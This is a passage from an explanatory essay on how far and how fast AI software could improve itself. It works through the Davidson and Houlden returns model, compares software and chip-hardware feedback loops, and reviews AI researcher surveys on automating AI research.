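Suppose λ is 0.3 and β is 0.15, so that r is 2, and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes about 10% less time than the one before. If r never changed, software would reach the lower ceiling after just under nine months and the higher one after about ten. The 33 doublings between the two ceilings would take about five weeks.

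In Davidson and Houlden's model, r drops by the same amount with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling. The table applies this rule to the example and measures distance in doublings, so halfway to the lower ceiling means ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement.

| Distance to the ceiling | Time to ceiling if r stays at 2 | Halfway if r falls | Three-quarters if r falls | Nine-tenths if r falls |
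|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 orders of magnitude | 9 months | 7 months | 10 months | 12 months |
| 16 orders of magnitude | 10 months | 11 months | 14 months | 28 months |

As r falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before until r reaches 1 at the halfway point, after which each takes longer. On the way to the lower ceiling, the fastest doubling takes about two weeks and the last takes more than four months. Growth levels off gradually, with most of the slowdown near the end.

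The lower r starts, the sooner progress slows. At Davidson and Houlden's median starting value of 1.2, r falls below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. If the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress would start to slow when software had improved only about 70-fold, so a slowdown would be poor evidence that software was near its limit.

Davidson and Houlden say their rule could easily be wrong in either direction. Returns might stay high until software was within a factor of ten of the ceiling, or fall much earlier if large improvements needed experiments the company couldn't afford. The constant-r case is also unrealistic because the 53rd doubling would take just over three hours. If no doubling could take less than a week, the last 33 doublings would take at least 33 weeks, and a higher ceiling would add months.

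### Better chips and more factories

AI could keep improving even after software reached its limit. Chips that did ten times as many calculations would still let a company run ten times as many copies or train a larger model. Software designed specifically for the new chips might also bring further gains. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares the software loop with two hardware loops, first one in which AI designs better chips, then one in which it builds more chip factories with the help of robots.

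| Loop | Main delay | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make the chips | About 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 5 orders of magnitude |

The software figure falls within the range of 6 to 16 but doesn't independently support that range, because Davidson worked on both estimates and their methods are similar. The chip technology figure has a firmer basis, since physics sets a minimum energy for the kind of calculation today's chips do. Davidson and colleagues expect only about two of the six orders of magnitude to come from current chip technology, and the rest would need new kinds of chips. The production figure assumes that factories and data centres use energy captured on Earth. Capturing all the sun's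 energy in space would add another nine orders of magnitude.

These loops are much slower at first. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but Davidson and colleagues estimate that making as many AI chips as already exist would take about a year. If the stock doubled every year, a tenfold increase would take more than three years, whereas software improved a millionfold in about a year and a half in the example with a falling r. Someone who had just seen that might well think AI had stopped improving, even though hardware was still adding to its capabilities.

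Davidson and colleagues describe a "bumpy" scenario of this kind, in which software quickly improves about a thousandfold and then slows down, while the hardware loops start slowly and later become extremely fast. They argue that AI could eventually cut the delays in making chips from years to days. As evidence, they cite fruit flies, which have small brains and can double their numbers in days. They admit that this doesn't show factories could double their output of general-purpose chips that quickly. The comparison is weak because a chip factory depends on thousands of specialised suppliers.

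### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers have mostly asked whether and when AI will reach certain levels of capability, so they give little direct evidence about where software gains would level off. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked about AI improving AI in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left one, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere.

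The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, each time "faster and better than the last time", so that capabilities grow exponentially and the process eventually needs no human help. This definition mixes exponential growth, which has a constant growth rate, with growth whose rate keeps rising, so two people could accept it while expecting very different progress. It also doesn't specify how long the growth would last.

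Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven participants mentioned compute as a possible limit and five mentioned data. One researcher at a frontier company said data "determines the ceiling of where self-improvement can get you". Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

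Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Either group could be biased. People at the companies see results before the public does, but their employers benefit from high expectations. Academics said their profession rewards scepticism, and one PhD student said colleagues might treat anyone who raised the subject as a crackpot. Field and colleagues didn't choose participants at random, and ten of the 25 came through personal contacts or recommendations. The interviews are therefore more useful for the reasons people gave than for the number who held each view.

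The research group AI Impacts has run much larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports answers given in autumn 2023 by 2,778 researchers who had recently published in one of six leading conferences or journals. Many questions went to only some of them. One asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming no major disruption to science. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047, compared with 2060 in a similar survey a year earlier.

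The answers depended heavily on the wording. When the question was about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2116, although the two milestones are nearly the same. On the question about tasks, researchers put a 50% chance 17 years away if they had to name the year, but 34 years away if they had to give the chance for particular years. Answers about how far software could improve, a limit that is much harder to define, would probably depend on the wording at least as much.

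Some of the forecasts already look too slow. Respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. But Genewein and colleagues cite a proof that OpenAI reported in 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of those problems. Respondents also expected AI to take 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper, and the evidence so far doesn't show that this forecast was wrong.

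Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade if each of five inputs had been halved separately. Respondents thought that halving the fall in the cost of computing would have hurt progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have hurt it least. If they were right, adding researchers without adding chips would help less than one would expect from the number of researchers. But an unexpectedly large share of answers were 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

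Researchers can identify bottlenecks that outsiders might miss, and their opinions show that many people who build AI take recursive self-improvement seriously. But these opinions can't establish how far software could improve, because nobody has worked with AI software near its limit. Grace and colleagues also point out that experts in AI research aren't necessarily good forecasters.

Measurements might eventually provide better evidence. Genewein and colleagues propose looking for "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict from the early stages of a loop when and at what level it will plateau. Researchers could run the same loop with models of several sizes and see whether the plateau rises regularly with model size. A rule that worked for small models might fail for frontier ones, but researchers could test it on progressively larger models.
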